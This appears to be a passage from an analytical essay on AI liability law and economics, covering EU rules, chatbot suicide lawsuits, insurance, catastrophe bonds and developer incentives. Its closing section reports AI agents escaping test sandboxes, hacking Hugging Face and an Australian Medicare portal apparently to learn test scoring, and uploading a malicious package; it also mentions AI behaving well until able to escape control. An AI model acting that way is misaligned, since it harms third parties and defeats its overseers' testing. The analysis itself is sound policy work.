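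### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Its main rule would have helped victims who had already shown fault, such as a breach of a safety duty. If the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that output had caused the damage, courts would have presumed the link between the fault and the output. Companies as well as individuals could have used the rule, for any loss that national law recognised, so it would have covered some of the financial losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes the directive less exactly, as a presumption of fault for a broad range of damages.

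Members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal in October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

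The Product Liability Directive already covers an AI system that injures someone in an obvious way, so the charger is a poor example of what a new law would add. Testing is a better one, because a company isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. That exemption might protect a developer whose unreleased model does damage during a test. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament see a gap here for European businesses as well as individuals. Kokalari's reply doesn't address this gap, because the AI Act lets regulators demand information and fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. Fines can still deter companies, though, and they don't require victims to prove anything.

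### Causation in the American chatbot suits

Families in the United States have sued several AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases avoid some of the usual problems of proof because the harm is evident and the complaints can often quote the conversations. Causation is still in dispute. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless an exception applies.

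The earliest of these suits was filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This distinction lets a case proceed but may make it harder to win, because a family has to show that a design choice, such as the app's imitation of a human companion, caused the harm, but can point only to words in the record.

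*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, so its case did not produce a verdict on causation. Stan also reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* summarises its defence, which is that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors before he used it. If he would probably have died without using ChatGPT, the family could lose even if it was badly designed. The referrals are more ambiguous. They show that OpenAI had built in some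 protection, but the family could argue that a system that detected danger more than 100 times should have ended the conversations.

OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that the company was blaming him for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint. OpenAI's argument is weaker here than it would be in a dispute over a wrong answer that someone relied on at work, because OpenAI could foresee that teenagers in distress would not follow the terms.

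In February 2026 a judge ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be handled together. The petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) alleges harm from features such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, and a tendency to flatter. According to the petition, the cases will probably involve terabytes of data and numerous expert witnesses. Few families could afford that alone, so sharing the work should raise *q*. But combining cases also takes time. The order paused all 12 until the courts assigned them a judge, and the Raines, whose case was the oldest, had opposed it. A federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

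Two newer suits are closer to the credence-goods problem, because the users wanted expert advice they couldn't judge. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medication keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that bad advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The pastor's case may be harder to prove, because he would have to show that earlier care would have prevented the embolism.

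In November 2026 Google faced a claim that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, as Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes early rulings that decided only whether cases could go ahead. The best guide to what a jury might do is a social media case from March 2026, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict shows that a jury can accept that a design choice caused psychological harm. However, Mondaq cites a federal court in New York that dismissed addiction claims before they reached a jury because the state's law required a physical injury.

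State governments have avoided part of the problem by suing over deception. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over deception generally has to prove that the claims were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This approach deters companies from neglecting safety, but it also deters them from promising it, because a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue.

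Developers' candour creates a similar difficulty. VandeHei and Allen point out that the companies that warn most honestly about their products also create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm, and expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A developer could argue in court that its warnings and tests show it was careful, and that may persuade some juries. But if it expects its safety research to help plaintiffs more than the defence, liability gives it a reason to do less research, or at least to write less of it down.

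### Would strict liability work better?

If fault and defects are so hard to prove, the law could stop requiring victims to prove them. Under strict enterprise liability, a company that sells AI commercially would pay for the injuries its systems cause, however careful it had been, though victims would still have to prove causation. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) describes this rule as mainstream tort theory's answer to AI's opacity, but argues that it could leave potential victims worse off.

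He argues that many people already have health insurance that covers their injuries. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer would often pay for the same injuries again, and customers would bear the cost through higher prices. Suppose strict liability made an AI service safer by an amount worth $20 a year to each user, but lawyers and overlapping insurance added $50 to the annual price. Each user would be $30 a year worse off.

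Whether strict liability does more harm than good therefore depends on how much it improves safety, which Geistfeld leaves open and which is hard to measure for AI. The argument against strict liability is also weaker for losses that victims seldom insure. Health insurers can often reclaim their costs from whoever caused an injury, which reduces the double payment but adds legal costs. A fine paid to the government could deter a developer as much as damages of the same size, without insuring anyone twice.

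Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried about insurance. They note that existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect specialised AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their argument answers the worry that insurers won't cover AI, but not Geistfeld's worry that customers will pay for the same cover twice.

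Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that enterprise liability can work better than negligence under certain conditions, and proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. An administrative body would award fixed benefits, and victims would give up their state tort claims for the harms the scheme covered. This would lower *D* but raise *q*. In the baseline example, a benefit of 5 that 80% of victims collect gives an effective liability of 4, while a court award of 10 that 10% of victims collect gives only 1. The scheme deters harm only if each developer pays for the claims against its own systems. Logue would not extend it to financial and legal AI, where he prefers existing duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability for failures to carry out instructions.

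Any such rule also has to specify which company pays. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional, such as a doctor, who can ask an AI system for advice and can check it at a cost. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the doctor can't see how much. The system's advice is right when it is reliable and right only half the time when it hallucinates, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives the right advice 90% of the time.

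If a doctor who uses an AI system is liable for harm to patients, the doctor has good reason to check the system's advice, but the developer has no reason to spend on accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor checks less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only when checking the advice is essential. Once the system is accurate enough to use without checks, the developer should be liable. Before then, a modest improvement in the system can do harm, because it may lead doctors to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. A rule that excused the developer whenever the doctor had failed to check would often do better than making the doctor liable, but a court would need evidence of whether the doctor had checked.

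Developers' standard terms make customers responsible for checking the AI's answers. In this model, that makes sense only if it leads customers to check. If a patient can't judge a chatbot's advice, making the patient bear the loss won't lead the patient to check the advice or make the chatbot more accurate.

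## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Even if victims could prove every failure, a company can't pay more than it has. Bankruptcy therefore effectively caps what the company pays in damages, even when no contract limits them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award.

Steven Shavell analysed how this affects care in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company spends *x* a year on care, and the yearly chance *p*(*x*) of a harm *H* falls as *x* rises. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as small as possible. But a company with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*, so it minimises

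*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. Once *H* is larger than *A*, it drops out of the formula. A company with $200 billion will spend as much to prevent a harm of $200 billion as to prevent an equally likely harm of $1 trillion.

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is worth its cost. But a developer with $200 billion at stake would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 million a year, so it would decline. It would adopt the measure only if it had at least $600 billion at stake.

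These figures assume that the developer is liable no matter how careful it was. If courts made it pay only when it had skipped the measure, adopting the measure would remove its whole expected loss of $200 million rather than half of it. The threshold would then fall to $300 billion, but a court would have to know that the measure was worth requiring and establish that the developer had skipped it.

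Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which is close to the value of the developer in this example. It was worth $965 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. On these numbers, Anthropic would have declined the measure in 2025 and would adopt it now. But larger harms are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 0.1% chance of a harm that size is worth $8 billion a year to society, but less than $500 million to a company worth $965 billion.

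Most of that $965 billion reflects investors' expectations of future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. The prospect of losing that value gives the owners a reason to take care, but victims couldn't collect it once it was gone. Suppliers might also claim what was left, since InterCapital counts about $145 billion in Anthropic's disclosed commitments to buy computing power.

Suing executives personally is another way to strengthen the incentive to prevent harm. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for harm to Floridians. An executive's fortune would cover little of a trillion-dollar harm, but the threat of losing it may influence how much the company spends on safety.

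In the worst disasters, nobody would pay damages. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law professor Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller disaster could still leave courts unable to function. In these cases, expected damages are zero however rich the developer is. The developer's staff would still have a reason to be careful, because their own lives are at risk, but they are a tiny share of the people who could be harmed.

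### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part. Participants who suffered side effects could sue for their injuries, and the court would also make the developer pay for the danger of using a system that would deceive people.

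In the trillion-dollar example, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If near misses happen once a year on average, there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, and charging the developer $1 billion for each would make it bear the full risk. If there are only ten for every catastrophe, the charge must be $100 billion each. With fewer than five, the charge would exceed the developer's $200 billion. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if near misses are rare, and suggests that government approval of new systems may then be necessary.

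The most dangerous systems may have the fewest near misses. Weil notes that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Developers could also avoid the damages by preventing or hiding small failures without reducing the chance of a large one.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The constitutional problem is serious, because punitive damages of $1 billion for a near miss that did $10 million of harm would be 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court's usual limit is less than ten times. Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary wildly, so a developer might benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

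### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay toward the harm from a catastrophe before any catastrophe happened, through a yearly premium based on the risk. A safer developer would pay less. But little such insurance is for sale. The table draws on *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

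| Insurance | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Businesses' general liability | Insurers have had a standard exclusion for generative AI since January, but many existing policies still cover AI without mentioning it |
| AI agents | The body that writes standard policy terms was drafting exclusions in July |
| Specialist AI insurance | Covers risks such as wrong output, usually up to $25 million or $50 million per customer |
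| OpenAI's own cover | Reportedly up to $300 million for emerging AI risks |

By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. But insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own.

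CSIS also reproduces an industry analysis of 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations of risk and policy type, insurers excluded 90, offered limited cover for nine and fully covered 13. The risks they still covered included injuries and physical damage caused by defective AI.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They normally rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time, but one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. They also can't easily see which models their customers use, or how carefully they use them.

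Developers' insurance already does not fully cover ordinary lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI's $300 million in insurance would cover 0.03% of a trillion-dollar harm.

### Would compulsory insurance make developers safer?

If an insurer covered the full $1 trillion and priced the risk accurately, the safety measure would lower the premium by $500 million a year, and the developer would adopt it. With a $300 million policy, the reduction would be only $150,000 a year. Since the developer already has $200 billion of its own at stake, it would need another $400 billion of insurance, more than 1,300 times OpenAI's reported cover, before the measure paid for itself.

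Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a policy fully covers a $200 million harm and the premium doesn't depend on the developer's precautions, the developer has little financial reason to prevent that harm. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions and charging riskier customers more.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. This depends partly on how careful the customer would have been without insurance. A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe already takes too little care, so an insurer has more room to improve its precautions. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the developer's customers. They should help less with small risks and faulty products, because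 buyers and ordinary liability already put some pressure on the seller.

Insurers have a mixed record as safety regulators. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers mostly failed in this role. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the attackers.

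Nuclear insurers did better, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, but did the research before joining it.

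CSIS doubts that the nuclear example applies to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all under one federal regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of different ways. This is a good objection to insuring every AI user the way reactor operators are insured, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and an insurer could inspect them all. Estimating their risk would be harder, because the models change quickly and even millions of tests without a failure can't rule out a rare catastrophe. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based only on a developer's size and activity, would discourage the developer from taking too much risk. But such a premium wouldn't reward the developer in the example for adopting the $300 million measure.

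Trout's preferred rule would require insurance only for catastrophes, ideally from a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Unlike a certifier, a mutual would lose money if it misjudged a developer. The rule would ban captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. A captive holds only the developer's own money, so the developer has no more at stake than before. A mutual would be more independent, but it would also need a great deal of outside capital to provide $400 billion of cover.

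### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, its rivals should pay the rest. Many American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, who cover some of the claims when a competitor fails. Friedman wants the proposal to raise more money for victims and give developers a reason to watch one another.

Suppose the industry has five developers with $200 billion each, together enough to pay for the trillion-dollar harm. The developer considering the safety measure still gains only $100 million from adopting it. But its four rivals would owe the other $800 billion if the harm occurred, so they gain $400 million if it adopts the measure. They could pay the $200 million by which the measure's cost exceeds the developer's own gain and still be $200 million better off, or they could agree on a safety standard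 that requires the measure.

The threat of having to pay may not lead to such an agreement, because each rival would prefer the others to pay and none can easily check what another developer does in private. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI progress. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests that the law creating shared liability should explicitly exempt them.

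Sharing the cost could also make a developer more reckless, since others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible developer has spent all its own money, so it would still risk losing the first $200 billion. But a catastrophe bad enough to bankrupt one developer would probably reduce the value of all the others, so much of the $800 billion might disappear when victims needed it.

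### A government fee for dangerous training

Governments already insure some risks that private insurers avoid. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled partly on the one Congress created for nuclear power in 1957. A backstop can compensate victims, but it makes developers more careful only if their fees depend on the risk they create. Trout complains that the American nuclear scheme based each plant's fee on its maximum power output, which gave the operator no reason to run the plant more safely.

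In the 2024 paper, Trout instead proposes a compulsory indemnity, in which developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run and the government would cover catastrophic losses. In the trillion-dollar example, an accurate fee would be $1 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it, so the developer would adopt the measure. Because developers pay in advance, the fee gives them a reason to take precautions even against a disaster that no court would survive. For that risk, the fee is effectively a tax, since the government couldn't compensate anyone afterward.

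The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of experts choose an answer but the average prediction was 20%, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expert should expect an honest answer to do best if the others are honest too. A developer could still gain by understating its own risk, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when calculating its fee.

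The experts' honest estimate can still be wrong, and nobody has the data to check a figure of 0.1% a year. If they settled on 0.01%, the measure would lower the fee by only $50 million, and the developer would not adopt it. The fee must also reflect each developer's precautions. Trout suggests basing it on how much computation a training run uses, which could repeat the mistake of the nuclear scheme. A developer that paid the same fee with or without the measure, and no longer risked its own $200 billion, would have less reason to adopt the measure than it has today.

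Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which developers neglect partly because their rivals can use the results for free. The government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, but if a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

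### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also provide the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds like those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund, and the developer would pay them high interest. If an AI catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. The interest rate would depend partly on an independent safety rating, so safer developers would pay less.

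AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand interest of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of a trillion-dollar harm. A developer that spent $300 million to halve its risk would save only $5 million a year, even if its payment also fell by half. AI Frontiers hopes the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but that would still be too small to cover such a harm.

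Investors also have a reason to be wary of these bonds. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the price of AI shares, so investors could lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. The public might still learn something about the risk from a bond's price, but it would learn little about the worst disasters, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

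### Testing combined with limited liability

Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to its users, its developer would earn all of that as revenue, and the developer's liability can't exceed that revenue. The system has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 in harm. The expected harm is 200, more than the system is worth, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer expects to pay only 10 in damages, so it releases the system anyway. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that a developer that can't pay for all the harm may still make the right decision if it learns about the harm before a full release.

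If a regulator first requires a trial with a small group of users, and the trial reveals the harm, the developer withdraws the system because releasing it would mean losing all its revenue in damages and suffering a small share of the harm. If the trial shows that the system is harmless, the developer releases it. Damages of 100 are enough to stop the release because they take away everything the developer would gain, although they would pay for only a twentieth of the harm.

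In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer also chooses how novel its system will be, and more novel systems carry more uncertain risks. They prove that mandatory testing and limited liability together lead to the best choice whenever society should test before release. Limited liability alone can lead developers to skip the test. Mandatory testing alone doesn't stop them from releasing a harmful system, and even if a regulator must also approve each release, developers still choose systems that are too novel.

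The result assumes that the test reveals the harm perfectly. If the test misses half of all harmful systems, about five of every 95 systems that pass are still harmful. The average harm from a system that passes is then about 105, slightly more than its value of 100, but the developer expects to pay only about 5, so it releases the system. Real tests could easily miss that many, because failures may be rare and models may recognise when they are being tested.

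In the model, a small enough trial is also practically harmless, but AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Damages equal to revenue may not deter a developer that also expects a release to win market share or investors. A developer with other assets a court could take has more reason to hold back.

### Suing before a catastrophe

A court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, and the order doesn't depend on how much the company could pay. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

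The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

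Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites break-ins by AI agents and the companies' own warnings. According to the complaint, Anthropic admitted in an amended filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* describes a weaker warning in the company's filing, that there may be no single insurer able to cover one. Insurers routinely share risks that are too large for one of them, so only the stronger version would rule out private insurance.

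The plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property themselves. They argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may meet the requirement. They may find it harder to show that developing advanced AI is unlawful. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The break-ins strongly support the claim of interference, but they don't by themselves justify a ban on all new models.

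Such a ban would also stop useful work. In the trillion-dollar example, it would remove an expected harm of $1 billion a year, but also all the value of the new models. The $300 million measure would remove half the harm and let the work continue. A judge could order a measure like that instead, but someone would first have to identify it and persuade the judge that it worked. Either order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could carry on as before.

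## Harms to people outside the contract

In proving that honest selling is efficient, Dulleck and Kerschbamer count only the gains to buyers and sellers. This is reasonable for a gearbox, but not for brakes, which also protect pedestrians, or for an AI agent that can break into a stranger's computer. Third parties, who have no contract with an AI system's developer or user, have no influence on the prices that are supposed to keep the seller honest.

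### Safety that no buyer would pay for

Suppose an AI service costs the seller 2 and solves a problem worth 10 to the buyer. Extra safety would cost the seller another 4. It is worth 1 to the buyer, whose files it protects, and it prevents 10 in harm to outsiders.

| | Basic service | With extra safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | 2 | 6 |
| Value to the buyer | 10 | 11 |
| Harm to outsiders | 10 | 0 |
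| Gain to buyer and seller together | 8 | 5 |
| Gain to everyone | −2 | 5 |

The extra safety costs 4 and brings benefits of 11, but a fully informed buyer would turn it down. At competitive prices of 2 and 6, which carry equal markups, the buyer gains 8 from the basic service and 5 from the safer one. An honest expert would therefore recommend the basic service. Under the theory, the safer service is overtreatment and the basic sale is a success, even though the basic sale leaves people worse off overall than no sale would.

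Perfect verification doesn't help, since it only assures buyers that they got the basic service they wanted. Perfect liability towards the buyer doesn't help either, because the seller would save 4 and pay only 1 in damages.

Liability towards outsiders does help. If the seller has to pay for the harm of 10, the basic service costs it 12. No buyer would pay that much, so the seller provides the safer service for 6 instead. Outsiders gain 10, but buyers now gain 5 instead of 8, which gives them a reason to oppose the rule.

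A smaller liability could be enough. Buyers who can verify the extra safety will pay 1 for it, so an effective liability of 3 per sale covers the rest of its cost. If they can't verify it, they won't pay the 1, and effective liability has to reach 4. Verification therefore helps once outsiders have some protection, even though it achieves nothing alone.

Some buyers also care about outsiders. A buyer who gives outsiders' losses at least 30% as much weight as their own would pay the full 4 for the extra safety, but would need verification to know that the seller had supplied it. Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product is true even of the selfish buyer in this example, who would accept the extra safety for free but would not pay the full 4 for it.

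Outsiders could in theory pay the buyer 3 to choose the safer service and still be 7 better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such bargains can solve this kind of problem when bargaining is easy. But people can't bargain over an attack they don't expect, and millions of possible victims can't each negotiate with every developer.

### Garages that pass polluting cars

Vehicle emissions testing is a real market in which customers want something that harms others, because car owners want to pass even if their exhaust pollutes the air other people breathe. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests and can't compete on price, which is fixed at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether garages with more rivals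 nearby were more lenient.

A garage can gain more from a loyal customer than from an accurate test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Servicing and repairing a typical Jeep cost over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. Failing a car could bring in repair work, but the owner was free to have it retested elsewhere.

The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or 0.07 without those adjustments. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, the researchers estimated that one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

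The researchers looked for signs of cheating, because garages in busy areas might just see cleaner cars. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but the computer then shows some self-checks as incomplete until the owner has driven for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and one on newer cars, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the older cars. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. Garages run by police forces, universities and utilities for their own vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

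These comparisons are strong evidence that competition caused some of the cheating, but probably not most of it. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A few extra rivals would account for only a few percentage points of that. Public supervision didn't stop the cheating. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one per garage, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

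Other research finds that competition makes firms behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and misconduct hurt a firm's later sales only when it had strong competitors. The two results are compatible if customers punish misconduct that they dislike and reward misconduct that benefits them. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even a market with many small firms can resist misconduct, for instance if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche. An AI developer that sells mainly to safety-conscious companies follows a similar strategy.

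A driver with a faulty car wants the garage to cheat, but hardly any company wants its AI supplier to attack strangers. Most AI customers just want a capable model, soon and at a low price. That is enough to produce the result in the example above, where the buyer doesn't object to the extra safety but won't pay for it. Unlike the garages, AI developers can also compete on price, which gives them a further reason to avoid spending on things their customers don't notice.

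### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models were taking a hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the company's servers. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

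Hugging Face had to deal with the attack alone. According to KQED, it detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI has published open models on Hugging Face, so it had presumably accepted the platform's terms as a user. But Hugging Face was not a customer for the models that attacked it, and had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Those at risk included people whose information Medicare holds. They had no part in any agreement about the agent, and even a patient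 who subscribed to ChatGPT would have had a contract about something else.

In the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, the testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, putting anyone who installed it at risk. During the British government test described earlier, the same model attacked a software maintainer who had not agreed to be involved.

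Compensation is hard to trace because companies can settle privately. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's spokesperson listed three steps for the Associated Press: publishing reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that ignore their instructions. These steps may prevent another attack, but they don't compensate anyone for the harm already done. If the direct effects in Australia were as minor as the prime minister said, the government would have little to claim in damages, no matter how serious the breach could have become.

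Most, perhaps all, of these incidents happened in testing or development. In the theory, verification and liability both depend on a sale. During a test, no buyer can inspect the treatment or refuse to pay for it, and there is no price list to reveal the developer's incentives. Future customers may benefit from a thorough test, but they gain almost nothing from a stronger barrier between the test and other people's computers. In the example, the buyer's share of the benefit would fall from 1 to nearly 0.

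Developers have other reasons to be careful. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI accepted this substantial setback before any court had ruled, but only after an attack that it had failed to notice.

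### What an outsider has to prove

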